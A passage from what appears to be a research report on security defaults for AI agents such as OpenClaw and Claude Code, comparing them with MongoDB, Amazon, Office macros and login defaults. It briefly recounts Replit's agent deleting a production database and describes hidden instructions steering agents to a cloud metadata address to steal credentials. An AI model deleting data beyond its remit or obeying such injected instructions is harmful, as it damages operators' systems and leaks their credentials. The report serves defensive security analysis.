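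The other large group, the 47% on port 18789, could have been exposed in several ways. The agents may have listened on 0.0.0.0 by default, as Constantinescu says. They may have run in containers whose ports the operator had published, or the operator may have changed the listening address to reach the agent from elsewhere. In MITRE's case, the researcher gained control inside a container.

Hunt.io also looked up the owners of 2,500 addresses and found that 98.6% belonged to cloud or hosting companies. It concluded that most were intentional server installations rather than desktop programs exposed by accident. But home routers usually block incoming connections, so a scan would rarely detect an agent on a home computer, even one that listened on every interface. Rented servers often have their own public addresses. The share would therefore be about this high whichever account of the default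 is correct.

DigitalOcean, Alibaba and Tencent together hosted 74% of the 2,500 addresses, so they may be well placed to reduce exposure. If one of them offered a ready-made OpenClaw image with an unsafe network setting, many customers could inherit that setting without choosing it. Hunt.io did not separate ready-made images from manually configured installations, so its figures can't be used to tell how often this happened. It suggests that hosting providers could notify affected customers.

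The maintainers' account of ordinary installations is more likely to be right, and Constantinescu may have generalised from containers. This judgement is tentative, but installing a release from early February on a clean machine and checking which address it listens on would probably settle the question in a few minutes.

Operators may still expose an agent that defaults to loopback, because they want to reach it from a phone or another computer and loopback doesn't accept direct connections from other devices. OpenClaw recommends Tailscale Serve, a private-network service that provides remote access while the gateway stays on loopback. An operator who doesn't know about it may open the gateway to everyone instead.

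### What public configuration files contain

Scans examine agents from outside, whereas a configuration file shows some of the settings directly. On April 27, 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected every OpenClaw configuration file that GitHub's search had indexed. They found 104 files in 88 repositories. After they removed duplicates and files they could not parse, 82 valid files remained. The table shows how many had each protection. The row for other files is the total minus the groups they report separately.

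| Type of file | Files | Login | Command restrictions | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User backups | 36 | 29 (81%) | 0 | 0 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 2 (14%) | 0 | 0 |
| Community Docker templates | 7 | 6 (86%) | 1 (14%) | 0 |
| Other files | 25 | 14 (56%) | 2 (8%) | 0 |
| All | 82 | 51 (62%) | 3 (4%) | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that operators are protecting the wrong boundary. They argue that the 29 operators with a login in their backups had clearly paid attention to security, but had restricted only who could call the agent, not what it could do.

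The backups have a simpler explanation. They came from installations that people had run, so OpenClaw's setup program, which creates a login token automatically, probably wrote many of the files. The 29 logins may therefore be the result of that default, with little or no thought from the operators.

The low figure for active deployments seems to count against this. People had run those agents too, yet only 2 of the 14 files had a login, and the gap between the two groups is too large to be due to chance. The survey's method of detecting logins may explain much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues looked for the setting *gateway.auth.mode*, but the code that Fogel and Cohen reproduce works out the mode from the available credential when that setting is missing. An operator can also supply a password through an environment variable, which is set outside the configuration file.

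The 14% is better read as the share of files with a visible login setting than as the share of agents that had a login. Anyone who publishes a live agent's settings has a good reason to leave the password out of the file. Also, since January 26 a gateway without a login should have refused connections, so a working agent on a later version probably had a login set somewhere.

If the default explanation is right, logins should jump among files written after January 26, and most of the tokens should look like the ones the setup program generates. Zhang and colleagues report neither comparison, so their survey is compatible with the explanation but does not establish it.

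The count of zero sandboxes has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues searched for a setting called *tools.sandbox*, but OpenClaw's manual puts the sandbox settings under *agents.defaults.sandbox*. If they searched only for the name they give, they would have missed any sandbox switched on under the documented name. Their defence experiment also used *tools.sandbox*, and the sandbox stopped the attack, so the name may have worked in the March release they tested, or they may have used it as shorthand. Searching the same 82 files for the documented name would show whether the count is correct. A very low figure would not be surprising, because an operator has to turn the sandbox on.

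The files are not a fair sample of OpenClaw installations. People who put their configuration on GitHub may be more skilled or more careless than other operators. Nearly half of the original 104 files were templates, which may not belong to a running agent.

Operators can also inherit weak security from the templates they copy. Zhang and colleagues examined 393 community templates, from two collections, for SOUL.md, a file that tells the agent in plain language how to behave. Only 45% contained any security wording, such as a rule never to log API keys. Neither collection included a configuration file, so an operator who copied a template got instructions for the model but no enforced limit on its tools.

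### Replit and the claim about open defaults

An agent can also do serious damage when no outsider has gained access to it, as Replit's did when it deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues give that deletion as their example when they claim that open defaults lie behind every public incident they collected.

The exposed OpenClaw gateways are hard to reconcile with that claim, because Wang and colleagues class OpenClaw's default as tiered rather than open. MITRE investigated the January exposure as an incident and published its findings two months before their survey's April cut-off, so either their collection left this incident out or "every" is too strong.

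Wang and colleagues explain the Replit deletion in three ways, so it is not a clear example either. They blame the open default and the overly broad sandbox, and they also use the deletion to illustrate cumulative scope expansion, in which an agent's permissions grow gradually and never shrink. Their table of default settings does not include Replit's agent, so readers cannot check how they classified it.

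The three explanations point to different remedies. If Replit shipped the agent with access to live data, a stricter default could have prevented the deletion. If someone configured the sandbox too broadly, having a sandbox on by default would not have helped on its own. If the permissions accumulated over time, the agent might have started out safe, and permissions that expire would have been more useful than a different default. More than one explanation could be true, because a maker can ship a sandbox that is too broad.

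Wang and colleagues do not establish who gave the agent its access, so the case can't show whether defaults or operators were to blame. But if the live database had been out of reach during development work, the agent could not have deleted it.

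## What happened when other software changed its defaults

The OpenClaw scans of early 2026 recorded too little about logins to show whether the January fixes reduced the number of open agents. Other products changed unsafe defaults years ago, and counts exist for some of them from before and after the change. The closest match is MongoDB, a database whose operators left tens of thousands of copies open to the internet without a password. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the makers of connected devices had related problems and dealt with them differently.

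### Why people keep the setting they are given

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three reasons why people stay with a preselected option. They may see it as the status quo, so that giving it up feels like a loss. They may take it as advice from whoever designed the choice. Or they may not want to make the effort to change it.

"When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions", a meta-analysis, pools earlier studies that compared people who had to opt out with people who had to opt in. Across 58 comparisons with 73,675 participants, preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In the studies with a yes-or-no outcome, uptake rose by about 27 percentage points. The results varied widely, with 46 comparisons showing a clear increase, ten showing no clear effect, and two showing a decrease. A developer therefore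 can't assume that the average applies to a particular setting.

Two trained raters also judged which of the three reasons were likely to apply in each study, based on its design. Defaults worked better where the raters saw implied advice or a sense of the status quo, but effort made no detectable difference. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the result for effort, since few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. Effort probably matters more in software than on a paper form, because an operator has to find the setting before changing it.

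The alternative to a default is to make people choose. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an experiment in which 82% of people agreed to donate their organs when that was the default, 79% when they had to choose, and 42% when the default was not to donate. If operators behave the same way, a setup program that forces a choice between a login and no login might do almost as well as one that creates the login itself. That assumes operators understand what they are choosing, which is much less certain for a network setting than for organ donation.

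Published averages may also be too high, because studies that find nothing are less likely to appear in print. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found, if anything, signs that studies with larger effects were missing, though they caution that such tests can mislead when results vary this much. But a later paper, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022), reanalysed studies of nudges in general, meaning changes to how a choice is presented. Correcting for publication bias cut the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the corrected figure was 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. Maier and colleagues call the evidence for that group undecided.

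Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the correction assumes the true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a curve centred near zero would mean that a large number of negative results went unpublished. Alternatively, most nudges may do very little and a few may do a lot, and the data are consistent with both explanations. Either way, the average is of little use for predicting the effect of a default listening address or sandbox, so the history of comparable settings is a better guide.

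A default can change people's initial choices but have little effect in the long run. In another study that White cites, 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when it was preselected, against 50% when it wasn't. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied the long-run effects of automatic enrolment at nine employers. According to PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication, the new policies applied only to people hired after a certain date, so the researchers could compare 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. They found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Many people left their jobs and withdrew the money, and many opted out of the automatic contribution increases. Similarly, the number of agents that start with a sandbox would be a poor measure of the damage prevented if operators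 later switch the sandbox off or give it access to everything.

### How few settings operators change

Xu, Jin and colleagues presented evidence closer to the operator's situation in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (2015). They examined the settings of all the customers, many thousands of them, who ran one version of a commercial storage system. Only 25 of its 412 settings had been changed by more than half of the customers, and 223 had been changed by fewer than 1%. Smaller samples from the Apache web server and the MySQL database showed a similar pattern, although these samples came from files people had posted online, often when asking for help.

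Leaving a setting alone is harmless if the default suits the machine, but it can cause errors if it doesn't. Xu and colleagues also looked at configuration errors that users had reported. Someone had wrongly kept a default in 94 of 207 cases for the storage system and 24 of 45 for MySQL. One user of Hadoop, a system for processing large data sets, had left the data in the default location, a temporary folder, and lost it when a dozen machines restarted.

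The customers in this study were mostly professional administrators. *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) notes that cloud hosting has since brought in many people with little expertise or interest in managing systems, while configuration files are still written for people who understand each setting. Agents have probably widened that gap, since anyone who wants a personal assistant can become an operator.

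Xu and colleagues found that users are more likely to change settings with a visible effect than settings that affect a program's internal workings. This may explain why a safe listening address is harder to preserve than it looks. An agent that listens only on loopback can't be reached from the operator's phone, so the operator looks for the setting responsible. A missing sandbox has no visible effect until something goes wrong, so the operator has no reason to look for it before then.

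### MongoDB closes its network address

Early versions of MongoDB listened on every network interface (0.0.0.0) and required no password. A user reported the problem in February 2012, according to *It's the Data, Stupid!*, a post by the scanning service Shodan. MongoDB then changed the default in stages. From version 2.6 (2014), its official packages for the main Linux families listened only on loopback. All other copies kept listening on every interface by default until version 3.6 at the end of 2017, according to MongoDB's release notes. The company also continued to maintain an older release line with the old default, including a release from April 2015.

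Shodan counted open databases in July 2015 and again that December, in *It's Still the Data, Stupid!*. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) reports a scan from the height of the ransom attacks, and ITPro's *26,000 unsecured MongoDB servers hit by ransomware* (2017) covers a later wave. The most recent count is in Morag's *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back* (2026), a study for the security company Flare.

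| Date | Count | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Nearly 30,000 | Databases open without a login | Shodan |
| December 2015 | At least 35,000 | Databases open without a login | Shodan |
| January 2017 | About 56,000, half of them held to ransom | MongoDB servers found by a scan | Rapid7 |
| Later in 2017 | 26,000 | Servers hit by a new ransom wave | ITPro |
| January 2026 | About 3,100, of which 1,416 wiped | Servers with no access restrictions | Morag |

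The number of open databases was still rising more than a year after the first change of default. Shodan had hoped the new default would solve the problem but concluded in December that it had not. At least 4,266 of the open databases, or 12%, were running versions 3.0.6 or 3.0.7, which came out after the change. Shodan suggested that people either were deliberately opening the address to outside connections without adding a firewall, or had upgraded the program but kept their old configuration files.

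A third possible explanation is that some of these operators changed nothing. According to MongoDB's release notes, copies of version 3.0 that did not come from one of the official Linux packages still listened on every interface. The counts don't show how people had installed the program, so they can't separate the three explanations.

At the end of 2016, attackers began emptying open databases and leaving ransom notes in them. SecurityWeek's *MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks* puts the first wave at more than 33,000 databases within weeks. In January 2017, KrebsOnSecurity reported that so many attackers had joined in that they were replacing each other's notes. The same report describes MongoDB as open to anyone when installed with default settings, but by then this was true of only some copies and not of the official Linux packages. Hosting companies were part of the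 problem too, since Rapid7 found that most of those it looked at did not offer ready-made images with safe defaults for such databases.

Version 3.6 extended the local-address default to every copy, including existing ones that operators upgraded. Under the MongoDB upgrade instructions, operators who want other machines to keep connecting must name an address. An operator who had relied on the open default would lose remote access after the upgrade and have to decide whether to restore it, but one whose configuration file already named 0.0.0.0 would notice no change and stay exposed. TNW's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017) announced that this version would end the ransom problem.

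Open MongoDB databases did not disappear, although their number seems to have fallen a lot. Morag's count of 3,100 is about 90% below Shodan's last count, and roughly 1.5% of the more than 200,000 MongoDB servers he could find online. The safer default plausibly caused much of the fall. But the ransom attacks would also have pushed owners to close or abandon their databases, and the publicity may have alarmed others. Many customers have since moved to hosted databases, where the hosting company sets the network rules. Morag and Shodan may also have defined an open database differently, and without yearly counts from the same method, nobody can say how much of the fall followed version 3.6.

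Unsafe settings have survived in versions of the program repackaged by others. Morag searched three months of uploads to Docker Hub, a public library of container images, and found 763 images with a command that starts MongoDB on 0.0.0.0. Most had a few hundred downloads, but two widely used projects had more than 15,000 each. As with OpenClaw's container image, someone still has to publish the port. But these images require no login, so publishing the port is enough to give strangers full control. When Morag put unprotected databases online as decoys, all of them contained ransom notes within days.

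### Stock and flow, with invented numbers

If a changed default applies only to new installations, the old ones remain exposed until someone replaces or reconfigures them. The rise in open databases after 2014 therefore does not mean that the new default failed.

Imagine a program with 100,000 running copies, 20% of them exposed. Its maker ships a safer default, which leaves only 2% of new copies exposed. Each year operators replace a quarter of all copies, and the total stays the same. After *t* years the exposed share is:

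**2% + 18% × 0.75^*t***

| Years after the change | Exposed copies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 15,500 |
| 2 | 12,100 |
| 3 | 9,600 |
| 5 | 6,300 |
| 10 | 3,000 |

This default prevents nine out of ten exposures among new copies, yet a scan after one year would show that exposure had fallen by less than a quarter. In a growing market, the number of exposed copies could even rise, which would mislead a researcher who counted only those copies. If the total number of copies doubled in the first year and nobody replaced an old one, the number of exposed copies would rise from 20,000 to 22,000, while their share would fall from 20% to 11%.

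Suppose the maker also changes existing copies through an update. Of the 20,000 exposed copies, 15,000 inherited the old default. The operators of the other 5,000 chose the open address themselves, so the update leaves their setting unchanged. If 80% of the 15,000 take the update, 12,000 copies are immediately no longer exposed. About 8,000 would also remain if the maker changed the default only for new copies, but only after nearly four years.

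Some of the 12,000 operators would lose remote access they were using, so a maker may prefer to change the default only for new installations, as OpenClaw did with its tool profile. Existing operators then remain at risk and may not know that the maker now considers their setting unsafe.

### Amazon's public storage and server credentials

Amazon's S3 stores files in containers called buckets. New buckets had always been private by default, but customers kept making them public by mistake because the permissions were hard to follow. In 2018 Amazon added Block Public Access, a switch that overrides those permissions, and in April 2023 it began turning the switch on for every new bucket. Existing buckets kept their settings.

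*State of Cloud Security* (2024), a survey of customers' cloud accounts by the monitoring company Datadog, found that the public-access block covered about 79% of buckets, up from 73% a year before, while the share that was effectively public stayed at about 1.5%. One reason that share didn't fall may be that many of the remaining public buckets are public on purpose, for example to hold a website's images. Another may be that the new default protects buckets that were already private, and a survey of current settings can't count the mistakes it prevents.

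The other change concerned the metadata service, an address from which a program on a rented Amazon server can fetch temporary credentials. The original version answered any simple request, so an attacker who could make a web application fetch an address they chose could obtain the server's credentials. In 2019 Amazon introduced a version that first requires a token, which an attacker usually can't get this way, but it left the old version working by default. Amazon waited until 2024 to begin releasing new types of server that accept only the newer version by default.

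Datadog found that customers enforced the newer version on an average of a little under half their servers in 2024, up from about a quarter the year before. Amazon was changing several defaults around then, including the one in its own Linux system, and security teams were also tightening the setting. The survey therefore doesn't isolate the effect of any one default. It does suggest that five years of offering the safer version as an option left most servers without it. An agent that fetches web pages from a rented server is exposed to the same trick because a hidden instruction can send it to the metadata address.

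### Office macros and attackers who moved on

A macro is a small program inside an Office document, and for years attackers sent documents that asked the recipient to enable one. Office showed a warning with a button that enabled the macro. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove the button for files from the internet, so users would have to unblock them in the file's properties. Microsoft paused the change in early July after customers complained and resumed it later that month.

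Proofpoint, an email-security company, reported that month that attackers' use of macros in attachments had fallen by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, their use of Windows shortcuts and container files, such as disk images, rose by about 175%. Disk images suited attackers because Windows marks a downloaded file as coming from the internet, but at the time it often didn't pass that mark on to the files inside a disk image, so a document there could still run its macros.

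Most Office users did not have the new block by June, so it can't have stopped many macros directly during those months. Attackers may have changed their methods when they read the announcement. Microsoft had also disabled an older kind of Excel macro by default at the start of 2022, which probably accounts for some of the fall.

Proofpoint measured what attackers sent, but not how many computers they infected. Opening a disk image takes more steps than clicking a button, so the new methods may have fooled fewer people. If so, the default reduced harm even though attacks continued. But counting only macro attacks would have greatly overstated the benefit.

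### Login codes for existing accounts

Microsoft and Google both changed existing customers' settings, which many software makers avoid doing, to turn on multi-factor login. This requires something besides a password, such as a code or a tap on a phone. Microsoft has required it by default for new business customers since late 2019. In May 2022, the company announced that it would extend the default to existing customers who had not set up their own protections. Google enrolled more than 150 million existing accounts in its version during 2021.

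In February 2022, Google said that break-ins had fallen by half among the accounts it had enrolled. Microsoft said that organisations using its defaults had 80% fewer compromised accounts than its customers overall.

These are the companies' own figures, and they are uncertain for different reasons. Microsoft compared organisations that had the defaults with its whole customer base, and those groups may differ in size, age and attractiveness to attackers. Google avoided that problem by following the same accounts over time, but it gave no figure for similar accounts that it had not enrolled, so some of the fall could have come from other security work or from fewer attacks that year. Google also started with accounts that already had a phone number or other recovery method on file, and results might be worse for accounts that are harder to enrol.

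Even if given much less weight, the Google case is the best evidence among the five that a default can reduce incidents as well as exposure. Google also had more control than the other makers. It runs the login page, so its change took effect without anyone installing an update, and an owner who objected could switch it off.

### Factory passwords and the laws that followed

In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, recorders and home routers by trying about 60 factory usernames and passwords. Its controllers used the devices to flood websites with traffic. Many owners had never changed the password, and on some devices they couldn't. A warning on the box would have done little for those owners. Governments eventually regulated the manufacturers.

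The UK's product security rules took effect on April 29, 2024. A consumer device that connects to the internet or a network must have a password unique to that device or one that the user sets. The maker must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and say how long it will supply security updates.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software as well as devices. It requires makers to supply products "with a secure by default configuration", with an exception for products tailored to a business customer. The act entered into force on December 10, 2024. As adopted, makers must report actively exploited flaws from September 11, 2026, and meet the main requirements, including the one on defaults, from December 11, 2027.

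The EU requirement on defaults can't have a measured effect yet, although some makers may be preparing for it. Even a substantial effect of the UK rules on infections would be hard to detect. The rules apply to new products, so older cameras and routers stay in use with their factory passwords. Programs like Mirai also infect devices worldwide, and only a small share of those devices are in the UK. A better test would compare the login behaviour of the same product lines before and after April 2024, then count infections among UK devices of different ages. Without such a test, the rules are evidence of what governments consider reasonable to demand, but they provide little evidence of how much harm safe defaults prevent.

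Neither law covers much open-source agent software. The UK rules cover physical products but exempt ordinary laptops and desktops, so they don't apply to a framework that someone downloads onto a laptop. The EU act covers software that a maker supplies in the course of business, but excludes free and open-source software whose developers don't make money from it. An organisation that supports such software for commercial use has lighter duties, including a security policy and some reporting, and faces no fines under the act.

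A company that sells a product built on an open-source agent would probably count as a manufacturer and have full duties for the whole product. This could affect ready-made installers and devices with a built-in agent. But the act's requirement depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, and the act doesn't specify whether an agent must start with a sandbox or ask before it runs a command. A manufacturer could argue that broad access is the purpose of the product, much as OpenClaw's maintainers do now. Regulators and courts will have to decide to what extent they accept that argument.

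### What carries over to agents

MongoDB is a close parallel for the settings that control who can reach an agent. It had the same unsafe default address and no required login, and the same trouble with repackaged containers and with old configuration files that stayed in use after an upgrade. Judging by MongoDB's record, a safe default address and a compulsory login should eventually prevent most accidental exposure. A few per cent of operators would probably remain exposed, many of them through container images that someone else prepared.

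The parallel is much weaker for limits on what an agent may do once it has an instruction. A database that listens only on loopback can still serve an application on the same machine, so many operators lose nothing under the safer default. Operators lose far more when an agent's tools are restricted, as OpenClaw's reversal of its stricter tool profile suggests. Office macros are a better comparison, because some customers depended on them too. But Microsoft could insist on its stricter default partly because most people who open a document don't need its macros, whereas most people who install an agent want it to act.

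Attackers would probably react differently too. Closing a network port leaves them few ways to attack that server, but hidden instructions can reach an agent by many routes. If a default blocks one route, attackers can try another, as they did when Office stopped running macros. A sandbox or egress control is less vulnerable to this because it doesn't depend on how the instructions reached the agent.

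Better defaults may reach users faster in agents than in older software. OpenClaw was less than a year old in the autumn of 2026, so it has no decade of old copies like MongoDB's. Its user base is also growing fast enough that new installations alone bring a better default to a large share of users, though a bad default spreads just as quickly. Unless an agent's maker hosts the agent itself, it cannot change every account at once, as Google can.

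Nobody appears to have measured how changed defaults affect the security of agents, but OpenClaw's change of login default on January 26, 2026 could be used to test this. A researcher would need two scans that used the same method, one from before that date and one from some months later, and could then compare the share of gateways in each version that accepted commands without a login. A lower share among newer versions would suggest that the default worked, and the scans would also show how many operators were still running the old one. Careful operators tend to update sooner, which could also lower the share, so the best comparison would be between gateways first installed just before the change and just after it.

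## How operators loosen safe settings

A safe default protects a deployment only until the operator changes it. Operators often loosen a setting because something they need has stopped working and the change makes it work again. Administrators of web servers and databases had this problem long before agents existed, so researchers know more about their workarounds than about those of agent operators.

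### A blocked request and its quickest fix

Suppose a web server has to show visitors a page stored in someone's home folder. Shen, Shan and Zhou, in *Multiview* (2023), describe how the request can fail because the server's account may not pass through one of the folders above the page. The repair often goes like this:

1. The page doesn't load, and the administrator can't tell which folder is blocking it.
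2. The administrator searches for the error online.
3. A forum answer recommends a command, *chmod 777*, that lets every account on the machine read, change and run whatever is in the home folder.
4. The page loads, and the administrator moves on to other work.

A narrow repair would let the server's account pass through the blocked folder and change nothing else. But the administrator would have to know which folder that was, and the error message may not include it. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) traces many security misconfigurations to trial and error of this kind, and to software that gives administrators too little feedback when it refuses a request. Shen and colleagues cite what appears to be the same study as finding that 38.1% of the cases introduced a misconfiguration.

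Advice can lead operators to loosen settings even further. Shen and colleagues found that the answer with the most votes for one Apache web server problem was to turn off the server's access control altogether. They also describe an earlier diagnostic tool that recommended giving every user full privileges.

Operators themselves describe the same pressures. For *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations* (2018), Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues interviewed six members of a German network operators' group and then collected 231 survey responses. A former database administrator said that getting a new system working usually mattered more than finding the settings that make it secure. Another interviewee said that nobody with enough experience would use the *chmod* command, but "it's written on the Internet." A third, soon after leaving school and with very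 little training, had misconfigured a firewall and exposed a hospital's internal systems.

The six interviewees blamed management and budgets more often than the software, and rarely mentioned poor defaults. This is only weak evidence against the idea that better defaults would solve most of the problem, because people explaining their own mistakes have a reason to blame their managers, and six interviews are too few to rank causes.

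### Why the setting stays loose

Users complain quickly when a system locks them out, but they rarely notice that they have too much access, so an administrator may not learn of the excess until an attacker uses it. Dietrich and colleagues found that operators discovered misconfigurations through an incident, by chance or in an audit. Their results also suggest that most misconfigurations had not yet led to an incident, so a fix that granted far too much access would usually have seemed to work.

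TU Delft's *Simple human errors often cause cyber security breaches*, a summary of the research, lists the operators' remedies: reviews of incidents that don't assign blame, a second person who checks each change, and clear responsibility for each system. These suit a company with a team of administrators, but someone who runs an agent on a laptop at home has no colleague to check changes.

### Permissions that pile up in coding agents

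An agent can offer a broad fix itself, so the operator may not have to search for one. When a person keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code suggests a rule that allows them without asking. The rule has to cover more than the exact command, or a slightly different command would trigger the prompt again. An operator who has approved several downloads from a documentation site may therefore end up with a rule that allows downloads from any address.

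Claude Code stores these rules for a project in a settings file. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 of these files from public GitHub repositories. The table shows how many allowed some of the riskier commands with any arguments.

| Command allowed | Share of files | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| *find* | 29.0% | Search for files and, with one extra option, run any other command |
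| *rm* | 22.2% | Permanently delete files |
| *curl* | 21.3% | Download from or upload to any address |
| *git push* | 19.7% | Send code changes to a shared repository |
| *python* | 14.5% | Run any Python program |
| *node* | 14.4% | Run any JavaScript program |
| *bash* | 2.6% | Start a shell and run any command |

A person can approve more than they realise, as the first row shows. Searching for files sounds harmless, but *find* can launch other programs, so the share of files that let the agent run anything is much higher than the 2.6% that allow a shell directly. Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule that denied the agent something.

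UpGuard concludes that a significant proportion of developers who use Claude Code put convenience ahead of long-term security. The count supports a weaker claim. UpGuard counts each file as a user, although one developer can have many projects. Developers who never save a permission may have no such file, and those who publish a normally private file may be less careful than others. The 1.1% is also hard to interpret, because a deny rule that a developer or employer sets for all projects would probably be stored elsewhere.

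A single snapshot can't show that permissions accumulate. UpGuard says that a rule stays in the file once someone has added it, and Wang and colleagues count "always allow" choices among the causes of the scope expansion they describe. Neither measured how often people remove a rule. GitHub keeps earlier versions of published files, so researchers could probably measure this by comparing them.

Wang and colleagues estimate that one request to restructure a program's login code can trigger dozens of permission prompts, so operators are understandably tempted to save a rule that grants standing permission. OpenClaw's August release made standing permissions easier to withdraw, at least for recurring automations, but operators still have to look for them.

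A software fault can also make a saved approval cover more than the operator chose. Zhang and colleagues found 14 GitHub issues, filed between February and April 2026, that reported failures in OpenClaw's approval system. In one, an operator selected "Always Allow" for *whoami*, a harmless command that prints the current account name. OpenClaw added the whole command shell, which can run any command, to the approved list. Clearer instructions to the operator would not have helped, because OpenClaw recorded a broader approval than the operator gave.

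### Turning every check off

Another of the 14 issues came from an operator who downgraded after spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that friction drives people to abandon security. They don't say whether the operator switched to an older release or a looser setting. An older release would have been worse because it would also lack later security fixes.

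This is only one operator, though, and people who file issues have usually had more trouble than most. The other two issues that Zhang and colleagues describe concern settings that malfunctioned. In one, a user reported that setting *security* to "full" had no effect in version 2026.3.31. In OpenClaw, "full" means full access to commands rather than full protection, so the user may have been trying to get rid of prompts, in which case the complaint was about too much protection.

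Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option skips all permission checks. In his talk *Living dangerously with Claude*, Simon Willison argued first that people should always use it and then that they should never use it. His audience of Claude Code enthusiasts cheered only the first argument. Willison reports getting "enormous value" from agents with as few restrictions as possible, but he is also deeply concerned about the risks. He calls the mode "a different product", which suggests that its appeal is more than avoiding annoying prompts. Without prompts to answer, users can leave the agent to work alone.

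By June 2026 Claude Code offered a middle option called auto mode. According to Anthropic's manual, a separate model reviews the agent's actions in this mode and blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in it. In manual mode, people still choose between approving an action once and allowing it from then on. Auto mode lets operators avoid many prompts without removing every check, so some may choose it over the option that skips everything, depending on how often the reviewing model blocks legitimate work.

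### Making an opt-out narrow, visible and temporary

Operators sometimes have a good reason to remove a protection, so a product needs a supported way to do it. The harm from such an opt-out depends on how much it allows, whether anyone can see that it is in use, and how long it lasts. OpenClaw has opt-outs that illustrate all three factors, and some are better designed than others.

A narrow opt-out removes one protection and keeps the rest. For example, an operator can let OpenClaw's gateway listen beyond loopback, but only with a login. The gateway rejects example passwords, which would be an easy way around this requirement. It also rejects "undefined" and "null", which a faulty script might insert where a password should be.

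OpenClaw's *strictInlineEval* option, which the operator has to switch on, makes an agent that is already approved to run Python ask again before it runs code written directly into the command. The agent can still run an existing script without asking, but a hidden instruction can't as easily get it to write and run a new program in one step. OpenClaw's maintainers warn that approvals don't account for every way a program like Python can load code, and they recommend a sandbox where the operator needs a strong boundary.

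A setting's name can warn people that it removes a protection. OpenClaw begins the names of some risky settings with "dangerously", including one that lets a sandbox join another container's network, so anyone who later reviews or copies the configuration file will see the warning. But the maintainers decide which settings get the label. OpenClaw doesn't use it for running commands on the host without approval, presumably because that is the default, although Anthropic put the word in the name of Claude Code's comparable option.

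OpenClaw's audit command, *openclaw security audit*, makes loosened settings visible by inspecting the configuration and the permissions on the agent's files. The maintainers tell operators to run it after any change to the configuration and before opening the agent to a network. It can also test the running gateway by connecting to it. Among other things, it looks for:

- strangers who can message an agent that has powerful tools
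- a network address open without a login, or with a password shorter than 24 characters
- approved programs such as Python without the extra check on inline code
- configuration and credential files that other accounts on the machine can read
- plugins that load without an approved list

The audit reports a separate finding for each insecure switch that is on, so ten changes aren't combined into a single warning. Operators can hide findings they have accepted, but the report still shows that some are hidden. This is sensible because a warning might otherwise stay hidden after the reason for hiding it no longer applies.

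The audit's coverage is uneven, though. According to OpenClaw's manual, the check for insecure switches tracks six items, only one of which has "dangerously" in its name. The check omits more than a dozen other settings with that prefix, although other parts of the audit may catch some of them. The audit can also warn about commands that run without approval, but the maintainers describe that warning as a broad one about a default they chose.

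An operator can ask the audit to repair what it finds, but the repairs are deliberately limited. They restrict open group chats to an approved list, restore the hiding of sensitive data in logs, and tighten file permissions. They don't turn on the sandbox or require approval for commands, the settings that matter most after a prompt injection. These limits make the repairs unlikely to break a working agent, so operators have little reason to avoid them. But operators have to run the audit themselves, and someone who copied a quick fix from a forum probably won't. An audit that ran automatically after every change would reach more of the people who need it.

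Making an opt-out temporary is harder. Some OpenClaw switches let outside content reach the model without the usual safeguards. The maintainers tell operators to use these only briefly and for debugging, but operators have to remember to turn them off. The emergency override for unencrypted connections to some private addresses is more strictly limited. An operator can set it only in the environment of the program that makes the connection, not in OpenClaw's configuration file. If the operator sets it for a single run, it is gone the next time the program starts, and copying the configuration file doesn't copy the override. But an operator can still make it permanent by putting it in a startup script. An expiry date built into the setting would be more reliable.

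Maintainers can also withdraw an opt-out. OpenClaw once had a setting, *dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth*, that let browsers use the control page without the usual device check. The control page can now create the key for this check on any connection, even an unencrypted one, which probably removed the main reason for the override. The setting no longer does anything, even in an old configuration file, and a repair command deletes it. MongoDB's new default, by contrast, did not override old configuration files. Disabling an override this way avoids breaking existing set-ups only if the software has another way to do what people used the override for.

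### Settings that users cannot relax

A company administrator can take some of these choices away from the people who use the agent. Anthropic lets an organisation turn off Claude Code's auto mode, and explicit rules that deny an action or require a prompt still apply when auto mode is on. If the rules deny access to the production database, a developer who switches to auto mode to avoid prompts does not give the agent access to it.

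Administrators can use the same kind of control to loosen settings safely. In 2025, Anthropic recommended approving frequently used safe commands for a person, a project or an organisation to reduce prompt fatigue. Strict rules seem to need such approvals alongside them, because a developer whose task fails under a locked setting has the same motive as the administrator of the web server, and may turn to a personal account or another agent that the company does not manage.

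Locked settings are much less effective for individuals. A person who installs OpenClaw at home is both administrator and user and can undo any restriction, so home users need defaults they are willing to keep.

### Whether strict defaults lead to total bypass

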